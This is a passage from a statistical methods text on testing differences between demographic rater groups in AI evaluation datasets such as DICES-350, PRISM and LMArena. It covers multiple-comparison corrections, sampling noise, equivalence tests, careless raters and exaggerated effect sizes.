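Subgroup tests are rarely independent. In DICES-350, 12 of the 22 Latine raters are women, so if raters vary equally, the average for Latine women has a correlation of about 0.74 with the average for all Latine raters. The data include only two genders, so comparing men with everyone else is the same as comparing women with everyone else. Prabhakaran and colleagues report an XRR of 0.175 for both, so a single test appears twice in their results.

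Bonferroni's and Holm's methods remain valid however the tests depend on one another, but they are stricter than necessary when the tests are strongly positively correlated. If all 60 tests were identical, the chance of a false finding would be 5% without any correction, yet Bonferroni's method would still require a p-value below 0.0008. The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee holds for independent tests and for some forms of positive dependence. A version by Benjamini and Yekutieli works for any dependence, but with 60 tests it divides every cutoff by about 4.7.

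Westfall and Young's method measures the dependence and uses it. Applied to rater groups, it works like this:

1. Calculate every statistic for every group, and divide each one's distance from its average under shuffling by its standard deviation under shuffling. Without this step, groups of four would dominate because their values vary so widely.
2. Shuffle whole demographic profiles among the raters. Latine women remain a subset of Latine raters, so the overlap between groups survives the shuffle.
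3. Recalculate all the statistics from this one shuffle and record only the largest.
4. Repeat thousands of times.
5. For each real statistic, the corrected p-value is the share of shuffles whose largest statistic was at least as large.

A group's result then has to be more extreme than the most extreme result that chance produces anywhere in the table. If 60 overlapping tests behave like 25 independent ones, the cutoff for a single test rises from 0.0008 to about 0.002. GRASP already shuffles whole profiles, so it would only need to calculate every statistic from the same shuffles. Each shuffle assumes that no group differs from any other, so if some groups do differ, the corrected p-values for the rest are only approximate.

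The number of shuffles also limits how small a p-value the test can support. Prabhakaran and colleagues' formula divides the number of more extreme shuffles by the total, so it can give a p-value of zero. After 1,000 shuffles, a zero shows only that the true p-value is probably very small. The usual remedy is to add one to both numbers, which makes the smallest possible value about 0.001. That is above the Bonferroni cutoff for 60 tests, which a result could pass only with at least 1,199 shuffles.

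Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, applied a similar idea to predictive models, using the bootstrap. They estimated the gap between each group's average error and a target. They then resampled the data many times and, each time, recorded the largest distance in any group between the resampled gap and the original one. Small groups were again a problem, because their estimates vary so much that they would widen the margin for every group. Cherian and Candès therefore scaled each distance by group size, but held the scale fixed for groups below a minimum share of the data.

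They set that minimum at 1% in one example. In DICES-350, 1% of the raters is one person. The method's guarantees hold only in large samples, so it suits D3 or PRISM's larger groups better. An analyst who uses the method on ratings would also need to resample whole raters rather than individual ratings.

Their main application was COMPAS, a system that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. Among 6,781 people, they tested 58 combinations of race, gender and age, and flagged groups whose false positive rate appeared to be more than five percentage points above average, controlling the false discovery rate at 10%. They used the stricter family-wise guarantee when certifying that a group is treated adequately, because they considered a false certificate more harmful than a false alarm. Testing against a five-point margin instead of zero keeps a large group from being flagged for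 a trivial difference.

*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) criticizes audits that compare each group's estimate with a fixed threshold instead of using a hypothesis test. Suppose half of all people would call a conversation unsafe, and a rule flags any group whose estimate is more than ten percentage points from that figure. By chance alone, the rule would flag about 45% of random groups of seven people and 11% of random groups of 57. The thesis proposes Size-Adaptive Fairness Testing, which replaces such thresholds with hypothesis tests suited to each group's size.

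### A recount of the DICES-350 results

For DICES-350, Prabhakaran and colleagues' main measures were alpha, XRR and GAI. With 20 groups, that makes 60 tests:

| Groups | Tests | Significant at 5%, uncorrected | Significant after Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age (3) | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Gender (2) | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Race (5) | 15 | 4 | 0 |
| Race with gender (10) | 30 | 13 | 2 |
| All 20 | 60 | 17 | 2 |

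The two that survive are White men's GAI and Latine women's XRR. The paper's main table shows only the five race-and-gender groups with a significant result and leaves the other five to the appendix. In that table, 17 of 45 tests (38%) have asterisks, but the true proportion is 28%.

Prabhakaran and colleagues noted that they had many more significant results than chance would predict. At a true 5% level, chance would give three significant results in 60 tests. If their software follows the published formula, which counts only the tail in which a result falls, chance would give six. They found 17, more than either figure, but the tests are far from independent. All 17 come from seven groups, and four of those groups (Latine raters, Latine women, Asian women and White women) are significant on all three measures.

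Counting alpha alone removes some of this duplication. Six of the 20 alphas are significant, where the one-tailed formula would give two by chance. Twenty independent groups would produce six or more by chance about 1% of the time, and overlapping groups would do so somewhat more often. The data give reasonable evidence that agreement varies with race and gender in some way, but much weaker evidence about which groups account for the variation.

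Neither surviving result shows a group with a distinctly different view of safety. Latine women's XRR is unusually high, so they agree with everyone else more than a random group of 12 would. White men have a high GAI, but their average judgements still appear to track everyone else's closely.

The appendix adds four more statistics per group, for a total of 140 tests. Of these, 32 are significant before correction and six after it. Four of the six are for White men, and another is for voting agreement among all White raters. Voting agreement measures how well a group's most popular label for each conversation matches everyone else's. It was 0.552 for White raters, compared with 0.74 to 0.80 for Asian, Black and Latine raters. This is better evidence that a racial group's verdicts differ than anything in the main table. Prabhakaran and colleagues do not specify which tests they corrected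 together, and with the Benjamini–Hochberg method, that choice could change which results remain significant.

### PRISM's topic regressions and global tests

In PRISM's first case study, Kirk and colleagues ran far more tests and found a much stronger overall signal. They used software to group participants' opening prompts by meaning, which placed 70% of them in 22 topics and left the rest unassigned. For each topic, they then used a regression to predict whether a conversation was about it, based on the type of conversation and the participant's gender, age, region of birth, ethnicity and religion.

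Of the coefficients for personal attributes, 11% were significant at the 1% level, about 11 times the share expected by chance. The reasoning behind the Benjamini–Hochberg method implies that, on average, no more than about one in 11 of these significant coefficients should be false positives. This supports a real connection between who people are and what they discuss, but it doesn't show which coefficients are the false positives.

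The coefficients also overlap, which makes the number of significant ones hard to interpret. Each one compares a group with a reference group, so an unusual reference group affects all of them. Kirk and colleagues reported that participants from every other region asked about abortion less often than US participants did. With nine main regions, the US participants' higher rate could alone produce eight significant coefficients.

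Some coefficients for small groups may be significant only because their standard errors are too small. PRISM's 21 non-binary participants would have held about 115 conversations. A topic that makes up 1% of all conversations would be absent from those 115 about 30% of the time by chance. The group's data on that topic would then show no variation, and the standard error formula would make its rate of zero look almost exact, as the textbook interval does with seven unanimous raters.

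A statistically significant pattern can also be weak. The type of conversation was significantly related to 21 of the 22 topics, so Kirk and colleagues' instructions influenced people's choice of topic much more consistently than personal attributes did. The researchers also found that 84% of clusters of similar prompts were at least as demographically mixed as random sampling would make them.

A global test checks the single hypothesis that no group differs. For PRISM, an analyst could shuffle the demographic profiles among participants, refit all 22 regressions and record the share of significant coefficients. If that share rarely reached 11% in a thousand shuffles, the test would establish that some groups differ, without assuming that the individual tests are independent. The same approach would show how often shuffled DICES data give 17 significant results out of 60.

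A global test can miss a difference confined to one or two groups. Of the 56 raters who were neither Black nor White, 36 called the "lynching tree" conversation unsafe. If the three racial groups they belong to had similar rates, a chi-squared test across all five groups would give a p-value of about 0.13, although comparing only Black and White raters gives 0.02. Westfall and Young's method is better at detecting a single large difference than a global test that adds up evidence, but worse at detecting many small ones.

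A significant global test also doesn't justify testing each pair without correction. Suppose one of five groups differs from the other four, which are identical. That difference will probably make the global test significant, and the six comparisons among the identical groups have about a 20% chance of producing at least one false finding.

### Choices that also count as comparisons

Every correction depends on the number of tests, which may be larger than a published table shows. An analyst of DICES-350 can count "unsure" as a separate answer or leave it out, keep or remove the 19 careless raters, use two age groups or three, and compare each group with everyone else or with the largest group. With three possible measures of agreement, these choices give 48 analyses of the same question. If those analyses are equivalent to five independent tests, an analyst who reports the most striking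 result has a 23% chance of a false finding.

This can happen without any intention to mislead. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken call this problem the garden of forking paths. An analyst may run only one test, but if different data would have led to a different test, the p-value is still too small.

The choice of measure can reverse the direction of a result. In GRASP, White raters as a whole agree with one another more than random groups do when agreement is measured by how concentrated their answers are, and this result is significant before correction. When agreement is measured by alpha, which accounts for their tendency to answer "safe", they agree less than most random groups, but the difference is not significant.

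Mishra and colleagues' results depend on the standard in a similar way. One of their measures is how reliably a higher harm score goes with more severe content. The Latinx and East Asian groups had the lowest values when experts set the standard, while the Black groups had the lowest when the rest of the crowd set it. Both results had p-values below 0.05. Mishra and colleagues reported both and suggested that the crowd's collective judgement may not capture severity as historically marginalized groups perceive it. If they had published only one analysis, readers' conclusions about which groups stand out would have depended on which one it was.

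The Latinx and East Asian groups also appear to have been named because their values were lowest. Five ethnicities form ten pairs, so a permutation test should compare this pair with the lowest pair in each shuffle, whichever pair that is. Comparing it with the same two labels every time makes the p-value too small.

Kirk and colleagues warned that other ways of dividing PRISM may give different results. Prabhakaran and colleagues limited how many intersections they explored to reduce the risk of chance findings. Publishing the full list of analyses, including the ones that found nothing, lets readers correct for the number of tests themselves.

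### Whether exploratory work should correct

Researchers disagree about whether to correct for multiple comparisons when the aim is to find ideas worth testing. Prabhakaran and colleagues cite some who would avoid p-values altogether in exploratory research, some who would correct them, and others who think corrections make researchers miss important discoveries.

Correction does make real differences in small groups much harder to detect. A test with 80% power to detect a real difference at the 5% level has only about 29% power after a Bonferroni correction for 60 tests. An analyst who corrects may therefore miss most of the differences that affect minorities, because few members of those minorities took part. The error rate also depends on which tests are counted as one family, and that choice is somewhat arbitrary. It seems odd that evidence about Latine women should weaken because the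 same paper tested age groups.

However, uncorrected findings rarely stay exploratory. Readers who don't check how many tests were run will take 17 significant results for 17 real differences. Later papers cite the groups listed as significantly different, and a developer may adjust a model for them.

Prabhakaran and colleagues compromised by marking both levels of significance, and described significance testing in exploratory work as "a compass". Their approach is reasonable if readers can also see the total number of tests. The right level of caution depends mostly on how the result will be used. If a false lead only means recruiting 50 more Asian women, an uncorrected result is good enough. Changing a model's behaviour or publicly describing a group's values requires a corrected result, and preferably new data. Partial pooling is an alternative that draws small groups' estimates towards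 the overall pattern instead of raising the threshold for significance.

### Exploring on one half and confirming on the other

An analyst without new data can randomly hold back half of each group's raters, keeping all of a person's ratings in the same half. The analyst explores the other half freely, writes down a few specific predictions and tests only those on the held-out raters. The correction for multiple testing then has to cover only those tests, perhaps three, regardless of how many groupings, cutoffs and measures the analyst tried during exploration, because none of those choices used the held-out raters' data.

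The drawback of splitting the data is lower precision. Halving the number of raters increases the standard error by about 40%, and a group of nine becomes a group of four and a group of five. If a test on the full dataset has 80% power to detect a difference, the same test has 51% power in each half, or 34% in the second half after a Bonferroni correction for three predictions. If the difference must be significant in the first half to become a prediction, its chance of passing both stages is about 17%, which is lower than the 29% chance of detecting it by testing all 60 comparisons on the full dataset with a Bonferroni correction.

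For groups as small as those in DICES-350, it is therefore usually better to fix the list of tests in advance and apply Westfall and Young's method to the full sample. Splitting the data makes more sense for PRISM's larger groups, or when the analyst has already tried too many options to list.

Splitting the raters can confirm that a result holds for new raters, but not for new conversations. Both halves of the DICES-350 raters judged the same 350 conversations, so a difference caused by a few peculiar conversations would appear in both. To test new conversations too, the analyst can explore with half the raters on half the conversations, then confirm with the remaining raters on the remaining conversations. This leaves half the ratings unused. Either way, the analyst must make the split only once, because redrawing it until the prediction succeeds would bring back the problem of multiple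 testing.

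## How sampling noise produces and hides differences between groups

Suppose ten groups of 25 raters judge the same conversation, and exactly half the people in each group's population would call it unsafe. There are no true differences between the populations, but each group's estimate has a standard error of 10 percentage points. The highest of the ten estimates will typically be about 65% and the lowest about 35%. The expected gap between them from chance alone is about 31 points.

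That gap is the standard error multiplied by 3.08, the average distance between the largest and smallest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The multiplier rises with the number of groups, from 1.13 for two to 4.09 for thirty. The table shows the expected gap in percentage points when every group's true rate is 50%:

| Raters per group | 2 groups | 5 groups | 10 groups | 30 groups |
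|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 11 | 23 | 31 | 41 |
| 100 | 6 | 12 | 15 | 20 |
| 400 | 3 | 6 | 8 | 10 |

An analyst who picks the highest and lowest of the ten groups of 25, and tests them as if they were the only two, will call any gap above 28 points significant. Chance alone produces a larger gap than that on average. A test that accounts for picking the extremes would require a gap of about 45 points for significance at the 5% level.

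Adding conversations shrinks these gaps but doesn't eliminate them, because each rater's tendency to judge conversations safe or unsafe still affects the group average. If the five racial groups in DICES-350 all had a true unsafe rate of 30%, and the intraclass correlation were 0.2, the highest and lowest group rates over all 350 conversations would still differ by about 11 percentage points.

### Why the smallest groups come first and last

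When groups differ in size, the smaller ones are more likely to produce these extremes. Suppose five groups have ten raters each, five have 100, and the true rate is again 50% everywhere. The standard errors are 16 percentage points for the small groups and 5 for the large ones. The highest estimate will come from a small group almost nine times in ten, and so will the lowest. *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons* (2009) describes large estimates as "a byproduct of large standard errors".

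In GRASP, the GAI is 0.312 for the four multiracial women in DICES-350 and 2.172 for the 41 people of other genders in D3, while three regional groups of more than 500 people have GAIs between 1.00 and 1.36. The small groups may really be unusual, but sampling noise would tend to give them extreme values even if they weren't.

### Subtracting the noise from the spread

Sampling error also inflates any summary of how much groups differ. A group's observed rate is its true rate plus an error. If the errors are independent and average zero, they add their own variance to the spread of the true rates:

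expected observed variance between groups = true variance between groups + average sampling variance

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) showed in *De-biasing "bias" measurement* that sampling noise inflates the observed spread between groups. They studied audits that compare a predictive model's accuracy across groups of people, but the same algebra applies to groups of raters. With ten groups of 25 and no true differences, the observed rates would have a standard deviation of about 10 points. If the true rates had a standard deviation of 5 points, the observed figure would be about 11, so the two cases are hard to tell apart from the observed spread alone.

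To correct for sampling noise, the analyst estimates each group's sampling variance, averages the estimates and subtracts the average from the observed variance. If the result is negative, the analyst reports zero. Lum and colleagues trace this estimator to 1954 work by the statistician William Cochran.

If 10, 11, 12, 14 and 16 people in five groups of 25 call a conversation unsafe, the rates run from 40% to 64%, with a variance of 93 squared percentage points. Subtracting the average sampling variance of 101 gives a corrected variance below zero, so sampling error is enough to explain the whole 24-point spread.

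In the "lynching tree" conversation, by contrast, most of the spread between groups remains after correction for sampling noise. The unsafe rates were 36% among White raters, 70% among Black raters and 64% among the other 56 raters. Subtracting the average sampling variance of 78 from the variance of these rates, 326, lowers the standard deviation from 18.1 to 15.7 points.

Lum and colleagues estimate the sampling variance of a rate Y as Y(1 − Y)/n, which is too small by a fraction of 1/n on average. This underestimate is 4% for a group of 25 but 25% for a group of four, and dividing by n − 1 instead of n corrects it. When each person contributes many ratings, the sampling variance also has to include the differences between raters.

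Other measures share variance's bias. Lum and colleagues examined six measures, including the gap between the best and worst groups, their ratio, and the average distance from the mean. In simulations that divided 5,000 people evenly into 5 to 150 groups, all six overstated the true differences, and the overstatement grew with the number of groups. An analyst comparing 15 age groups with 40 language groups could therefore conclude that language matters more, even if the true spread were identical.

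### Why the bootstrap needs a second correction

Resampling the people in each group to get an interval for the corrected variance brings the bias back. Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups of 50 people, with a true rate of 80% in every group. The sampling variance is then 32 squared percentage points. Each bootstrap sample adds further sampling error of nearly the same size, so the resampled rates have a variance of about 64. The correction subtracts only about 32, which leaves an estimate of about 32 when the true variance between groups is zero.

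Their double-corrected estimator subtracts both layers. If Y* is a group's rate in a bootstrap sample, the amount to subtract is the average over groups of:

2Y*(1 − Y*)/n − Y*(1 − Y*)/n²

The next table shows how often the 95% bootstrap intervals contained the true variance in 1,000 simulations. The unequal groups had 10 to 90 people, and the differing true rates ranged from 10% to 90%.

| Group sizes | True rates | No correction | One correction | Two corrections |
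|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | All the same | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| Unequal | All the same | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
| Equal | Different | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Unequal | Different | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

Lum and colleagues then trained a model on 1994 US census records to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. They tested whether its true positive rate, the share of high earners it identified, varied by race and by age. The smallest age group had about 15 people, or 0.1% of the test data. Without correction, the intervals for the variance excluded zero for both race and age, which would suggest clear disparities. With the double correction, both intervals included zero.

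Some analysts avoid the problem by dropping small groups. Lum and colleagues object that the audit then excludes people who may already be marginalized. They also caution that a small measured disparity does not show that a system is fair, since the analyst may have chosen the wrong groups or the wrong measure.

### Counting opposite preferences

Counts of how often groups prefer opposite models have a similar upward bias, because they treat a one-vote majority the same as a landslide. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses such counts to argue that a single leaderboard hides disagreement between groups. It proposes replacing the leaderboard with a maximal lottery, which assigns each model a probability so that a model drawn from the lottery wins, on average, at least half the time against any fixed rival. The robust version looks for the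 lottery with the best guarantee for whichever group it serves worst.

Khalaf and colleagues measured disagreement by calculating, for each pair of models, the chance that two groups, drawn in proportion to their votes, favour different models. They call such a disagreement a preference reversal. On LMArena, the voting site also known as Chatbot Arena, they grouped votes by the language of the prompt because the site publishes no demographic details. The five pairs with the most disagreement had reversal rates of 42% to 47%.

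The pair at the top of that list is Gemini 2.0 Flash and Opus 4. English-language users preferred Opus 4, based on 54 votes. Users of the other three languages preferred Gemini 2.0 Flash, based on 17 votes in Polish, 10 in Russian and 5 in Chinese. The published rate of 46.7% equals 2w(1 − w), where w is the share of the pair's votes cast in languages whose users preferred the first model, here 32 of 86. The same formula reproduces the rates for the other four pairs.

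The formula never exceeds 50%, so a rate of 47% is nearly the maximum and does not mean that almost half of all users disagree with the rest. The formula also does not account for the size or uncertainty of each majority. Five Chinese-language votes must produce a majority for one of the two models, even if Chinese-language users as a whole are evenly split.

Khalaf and colleagues observe that the largest reversals typically occur when English voters prefer one model and voters in the other languages prefer the other. Four of their five pairs fit this pattern. English supplies about 71% of the votes, and when one language has more than half of a pair's votes, the reversal rate is highest if that language stands alone. Such pairs would therefore rank highest whether the split came from real differences in preference or from chance. If users of all four languages were evenly split on a pair,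 there would be a one in eight chance that majorities in the other three languages all disagreed with the English majority. The 23 models form 253 pairs, and about 40 evenly matched ones would be enough to produce five such cases by chance.

Votes are spread even more thinly in HUMAINE, a newer collection that records each rater's demographics. Khalaf and colleagues kept 15 of its models, which form 105 pairs. The smallest ethnic group they list cast 1,392 votes, or about 13 per pair. Suppose two groups each cast 13 votes on a pair, and both truly prefer model A in 55% of comparisons. Each group has a 64% chance of showing a majority for A and a 36% chance of showing one for B, so sampling noise alone makes them appear to favor different models 2 × 0.64 × 0.36 = 46% of the time.

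| True win rate in both groups | Chance of an apparent reversal with 13 votes each |
|---|---|
| 50% | 50% |
| 55% | 46% |
| 60% | 35% |
| 70% | 12% |

Larger groups reduce the problem but don't remove it. The biggest ethnic group has about 136 votes per pair. If the true win rate were 55% in both groups, comparing it with the smallest group would still show a false reversal about 37% of the time. At that win rate, a group would need about 270 independent votes per pair to show the correct winner 95% of the time.

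To guard against small counts, Khalaf and colleagues limited the number of models and added one imaginary win for each side of every pair. The added wins pull each margin towards zero without changing its sign, so they do not affect reversals. They also resampled votes to estimate standard errors for the lotteries' results, but did not report an interval or a chance baseline for the reversal rates. Their theoretical guarantee covers error in each group's share of the population, but assumes that each group's win rates are known.

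The better evidence for their approach comes from a test on held-out votes, which doesn't depend on the reversal counts. They chose lotteries using 80% of the data and tested them on the rest, where the robust lotteries had higher win rates in the worst-served groups. However, a lottery over several models averages out some of the noise in the models' measured win rates, so the lowest group's win rate might rise somewhat even if all groups agreed.

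Randomly shuffling HUMAINE's ethnic labels and recounting the reversals would provide the missing baseline, the number expected by chance. The reversals would be evidence that groups have opposite preferences only if the real labels produced more of them than the shuffled labels did.

### The smallest gap a study can detect

Sampling noise can hide real differences between groups as well as create false ones. The standard error of the estimated gap, s, determines how large a true gap must be for a study to probably detect it. An estimated gap is significant at the 5% level if it is more than 1.96s from zero. For 80% power, the true gap must be 0.84s beyond that threshold, because a normally distributed estimate has an 80% chance of exceeding a point 0.84 standard errors below its mean. The smallest gap detectable with 80% power is therefore 2.8s.

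For one item and two groups of k raters, with rates near 50%, s is √(2 × 0.25/k). This gives:

smallest detectable gap = 2.8 × √(0.5/k) ≈ 1.98/√k

With 25 raters per group, the smallest detectable gap is about 40 percentage points. Detecting a gap of 10 points takes about 390 raters per group, because halving the gap quadruples the number of raters needed. A Bonferroni correction for 60 comparisons raises the smallest gap detectable with 25 raters per group to about 59 points.

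When group sizes differ, the smaller group limits how precisely the two can be compared. PRISM has 31 Muslim participants, and on a yes-or-no survey question, comparing them with everyone else has 80% power only for gaps of about 25 points or more. Recruiting thousands more non-Muslims would barely change that figure, because nearly all the sampling error comes from the group of 31.

Averaging over many conversations reduces sampling noise but doesn't eliminate it. In DICES-350, the standard error of the gap between Black and White raters' overall unsafe rates is about 6 points, so the study can detect average differences of about 17 points or more. It would probably miss a consistent ten-point difference between the two groups, which would be large enough to matter to a chatbot developer.

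### When a null result is evidence of agreement

If two groups of 25 truly differ by 20 points on an item, the comparison has only 29% power, so the result will be non-significant 71% of the time. A non-significant result is therefore weak evidence that the groups agree.

An equivalence test can supply the missing evidence. The analyst first chooses a margin, the largest gap that would make no practical difference, and then treats a gap at least that large as the hypothesis to reject. The usual version consists of two one-sided tests:

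1. Test whether the true gap is above the lower margin, for example −10 points.
2. Test whether it is below the upper margin, here +10 points.
3. Conclude that the groups are practically equivalent only if both tests are significant at the 5% level.

This amounts to checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies between the two margins. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each of the two tests allows a 5% error on one side.

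The 90% interval for the gap between women and men on the "lynching tree" conversation runs from about 10 points higher among men to 22 points higher among women, so the data rule out only a gap larger than 22 points.

Showing equivalence takes slightly more people than showing a difference of the same size. If the two groups' true rates are identical, the margin has to be about 2.93s for an 80% chance of success:

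| Raters per group | Gap detectable with 80% power | Margin for an 80% chance of showing equivalence |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 40 points | 41 points |
| 50 | 28 points | 29 points |
| 100 | 20 points | 21 points |
| 400 | 10 points | 10 points |
| 1,600 | 5 points | 5 points |

The analyst should base the equivalence margin on the consequences of being wrong. A 10-point gap between groups in offence at a joke might be tolerable even when a 3-point gap in detecting threats is not. The analyst should also set the margin before seeing the ratings, because anyone who picks it afterwards can make it wide enough to declare almost any two groups equivalent.

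The same margin is useful when the groups differ. An interval entirely outside the margin shows a difference large enough to matter, while one that excludes zero but overlaps the margin shows only that some difference exists. For example, the gap between Black and White raters on the "lynching tree" conversation has a 95% interval of about 5 to 55 points. With a margin of ten points, this interval shows that the two groups differ, but not that the difference is large enough to matter.

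### Opposite effects that cancel in a merged group

Analysts often merge small groups, which reduces sampling error but can hide the difference they are looking for. Suppose 30 participants from one country prefer model A in 65% of comparisons and 30 from another prefer it in 35%, while everyone else is at 50%. Merging the two countries into one region gives 50%, so the region appears to have no distinctive view. With 40 people from the first country and 20 from the second, the region would be at 55%. The regional figure depends on how many people were recruited from each country as much as on their preferences. This is a particular concern for PRISM, whose 60 Asian-born participants come from fifteen places.

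GRASP may contain an example of a combined estimate that hides differences between subgroups. White raters have an unremarkable GAI of 0.908 overall, but the value is 1.262 for White men and 0.752 for White women. The women's result was not significant after correction for multiple tests, so it needs confirmation.

Differences between two groups can also cancel out across items, for example when one group is stricter about jokes on religion but more relaxed about political insults. To find such differences, the analyst has to compare the groups within each type of conversation, with the types chosen in advance.

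A study can keep groups separate and still miss the contrast between them. With 30 people from each of the two countries, even their 30-point gap on a single comparison would be statistically significant only about two times in three.

### Careless raters

Raters who answer without reading make groups look more alike than they are. If a share c of each group answers at random, the expected gap shrinks to (1 − c) times its true size. With 20% of each group answering randomly, a 20-point gap becomes 16 points, and the study needs about 56% more raters to keep the same power.

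Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, separate this kind of noise from disagreement rooted in people's beliefs and experience, which researchers want to keep. They recommend practice rounds, short sessions and clear instructions to reduce the noise. In their study, 86 people judged whether questions taken from PRISM called for a subjective or value-based answer. Six failed an attention check and were excluded. If those six, 7% of the group, had answered at random, keeping them would have raised the number of raters needed by about 16%. An attention check also won't catch everyone who loses concentration later.

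Carelessness can also create a gap if it is more common in one group. Suppose attentive people in both groups call 30% of conversations unsafe, but a fifth of one group answers at random and so says "unsafe" half the time. That group's rate rises to 34%. A larger sample would make this false four-point difference more convincing.

Filtering out careless raters can also remove attentive raters who hold unpopular opinions. MACE, a widely used statistical model, estimates each rater's competence on the assumption that every item has one correct label, so someone who often disagrees with the consensus tends to get a low score. *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (Schäfer, Combs and colleagues, 2024) reports that raters with particularly low MACE scores were removed from POPQUORN. If some of those raters belonged to a small group with a distinct view, removing them reduced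 the differences that the dataset was meant to measure.

### NUTMEG and the missing minority ratings

*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) presents a model meant to remove the effects of carelessness while keeping disagreement between groups. The model assumes that each group has its own correct label for every item, that attentive raters give their group's label, and that inattentive raters answer only from personal habit. It uses the ratings and the raters' group memberships to estimate how often each rater pays attention and what label each group would give.

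Ivey and colleagues tested it on simulated data, where they knew the right answers. They created 150 raters, split into a majority and a minority, and 500 items with two possible labels. The groups held opposite views on 20% of the items, and raters answered carelessly 10% of the time on average. The researchers then varied the minority's share of the raters from 10% to 50% and the number of annotations per item from 3 to 15.

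When the minority made up 30% of the pool (45 people), the model could recover the minority's labels with 92% accuracy from five annotations per item. When the minority made up 10% (15 people), the model needed more than 15 annotations per item to reach the same accuracy.

If a minority makes up 30% of the annotator pool and each item gets five annotations, items average 1.5 minority ratings. The average is the same with a 10% minority and 15 annotations per item. About one item in six has no minority rating in the first case, and about one in five has none in the second. With a 10% minority and only five annotations per item, nearly 60% of items have no minority rating. Ivey and colleagues recommend making sure that each group covers enough items, instead of just collecting more annotations from everyone.

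The 92% accuracy should also be compared with a baseline of 80%. The two groups agreed on 80% of the items, so a method that perfectly recovered the majority's labels and assigned them to the minority would reach that accuracy. At 92% accuracy, 40 of the 500 labels are wrong. If all 40 were on the 100 items where the groups disagreed, the model would have missed 40% of the real disagreements.

In a separate experiment with a 20% minority and five annotations per item, raising the share of careless answers from 0 to 25% reduced accuracy for the minority by an average of 4.2%. NUTMEG's estimates of raters' competence correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE. NUTMEG also overestimated disagreement when the groups almost always agreed and underestimated it when they almost always disagreed, so its errors both created and hid differences.

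Real groups are harder to study than these simulated ones because their members disagree. In the simulation, all attentive members of a group give the same answer, so a rating from any one of them reveals the group's label. In the "lynching tree" conversation, 70% of Black raters said "unsafe", so a single rating would be weak evidence of the majority view.

Ivey and colleagues also trained language models on POPQUORN labels cleaned with NUTMEG. This improved predictions of each group's politeness ratings but made no significant difference for offensiveness. They interpreted the offensiveness result as a case with no systematic variation between groups. But POPQUORN has fewer than nine offensiveness ratings per comment, so a group that makes up a tenth of the raters supplies less than one per comment on average. With so few ratings, the groups may have disagreed in ways the method could not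 detect.

### Why significant gaps from small groups are too large

Low-powered studies occasionally produce significant results, which usually exaggerate the true effect. Gelman and Carlin (2014) proposed two measures of error in significant results in *Beyond Power Calculations*. The exaggeration ratio, or Type M (magnitude) error, is the average size of significant estimates divided by the size of the true effect. The Type S (sign) error rate is the probability that a significant estimate points in the wrong direction.

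Gelman and Carlin give the example of a 2013 psychology article that compared the voting preferences of women at different points in the menstrual cycle. It reported a difference of 17 percentage points with a p-value of 0.035. That p-value puts the estimate 2.1 standard errors from zero, so the standard error was 17/2.1 = 8.1 points. Gelman and Carlin considered 2 points to be at the upper end of plausible true differences, because Barack Obama's overall support had varied by only 7 points during the entire 2012 campaign.

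The rest is a calculation about what would happen if someone repeated the study many times:

1. An estimate is significant only if it is beyond 1.96 × 8.1 = 15.9 points in either direction.
2. If the true difference is 2 points, the estimate exceeds +15.9 in 4.3% of repetitions and falls below −15.9 in 1.4%.
3. The power is the sum of these, about 6%.
4. The sign is wrong in 1.4/5.7, or 24%, of the significant results.
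5. Every significant estimate is at least eight times too large, and the average one is 9.7 times too large.

Over all repetitions, the estimates average 2 points, so they are unbiased. The exaggeration comes entirely from keeping only the significant ones.

The same calculation applies to rater groups. For two groups of 25 judging one item, the standard error of the gap is 14.1 points when the rates are near 50%. Using that value throughout gives:

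| True gap | Power | Wrong sign among significant results | Average significant gap | Exaggeration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 6% | 16% | 34 points | 6.7 times |
| 10 points | 11% | 4% | 34 points | 3.4 times |
| 20 points | 29% | 0.1% | 37 points | 1.8 times |
| 30 points | 56% | under 0.1% | 40 points | 1.3 times |
| 40 points | 81% | under 0.1% | 45 points | 1.1 times |

Statistically significant gaps average between 34 and 45 points whether the true gap is 5 points or 40, so a published gap of 35 points is weak evidence of the true gap's size. In groups of almost this size, Black and White raters differed by 34 points on the "lynching tree" conversation. The subject gives good reason to expect a substantial difference, but 34 points is not a reliable estimate of its size.

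*Confidence intervals with control of the sign error in low power settings* (2016) found that estimates are very unlikely to have the wrong sign once power exceeds 30%, but can still be substantially exaggerated at higher power. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) found that in language-model comparisons, both errors increase as samples and true differences get smaller.

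An exaggerated estimate can also make the next study too small. Suppose researchers find a 34-point gap with 25 raters per group and use it to plan a replication with 80% power. They would calculate that they need 34 raters per group. If the true gap is 10 points, the replication has only 13% power and will probably find no significant difference. The researchers, who first overestimated the gap, may then wrongly conclude that the groups agree.

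### Choosing a plausible true gap

Gelman and Carlin's calculation depends on the assumed true effect. They insist that this assumption should come from outside the study, for example from reviews or larger datasets, because using the observed estimate carries its exaggeration into the calculation. When outside evidence is poor, they recommend trying a range of values. For DICES, the range should include modest gaps between groups, since most of the variation between raters occurs among people who share recorded attributes.

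Statisticians disagree about how useful the calculation is. Gelman (2016), in *More on my paper with John Carlin on Type M and Type S errors*, wrote that he would not typically use these tools because he prefers not to summarize evidence by statistical significance at all. Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool*, found this surprising because Gelman's original article with Carlin recommended such calculations both before and after data collection.

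*Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* argues that neither error rate helps much in designing studies or interpreting their results. It recommends testing whether an effect exceeds a stated minimum, which directly addresses the worry about trivial differences. To address exaggeration, it prefers estimates adjusted for selection, or the critical effect size, the smallest observed effect that would be statistically significant.

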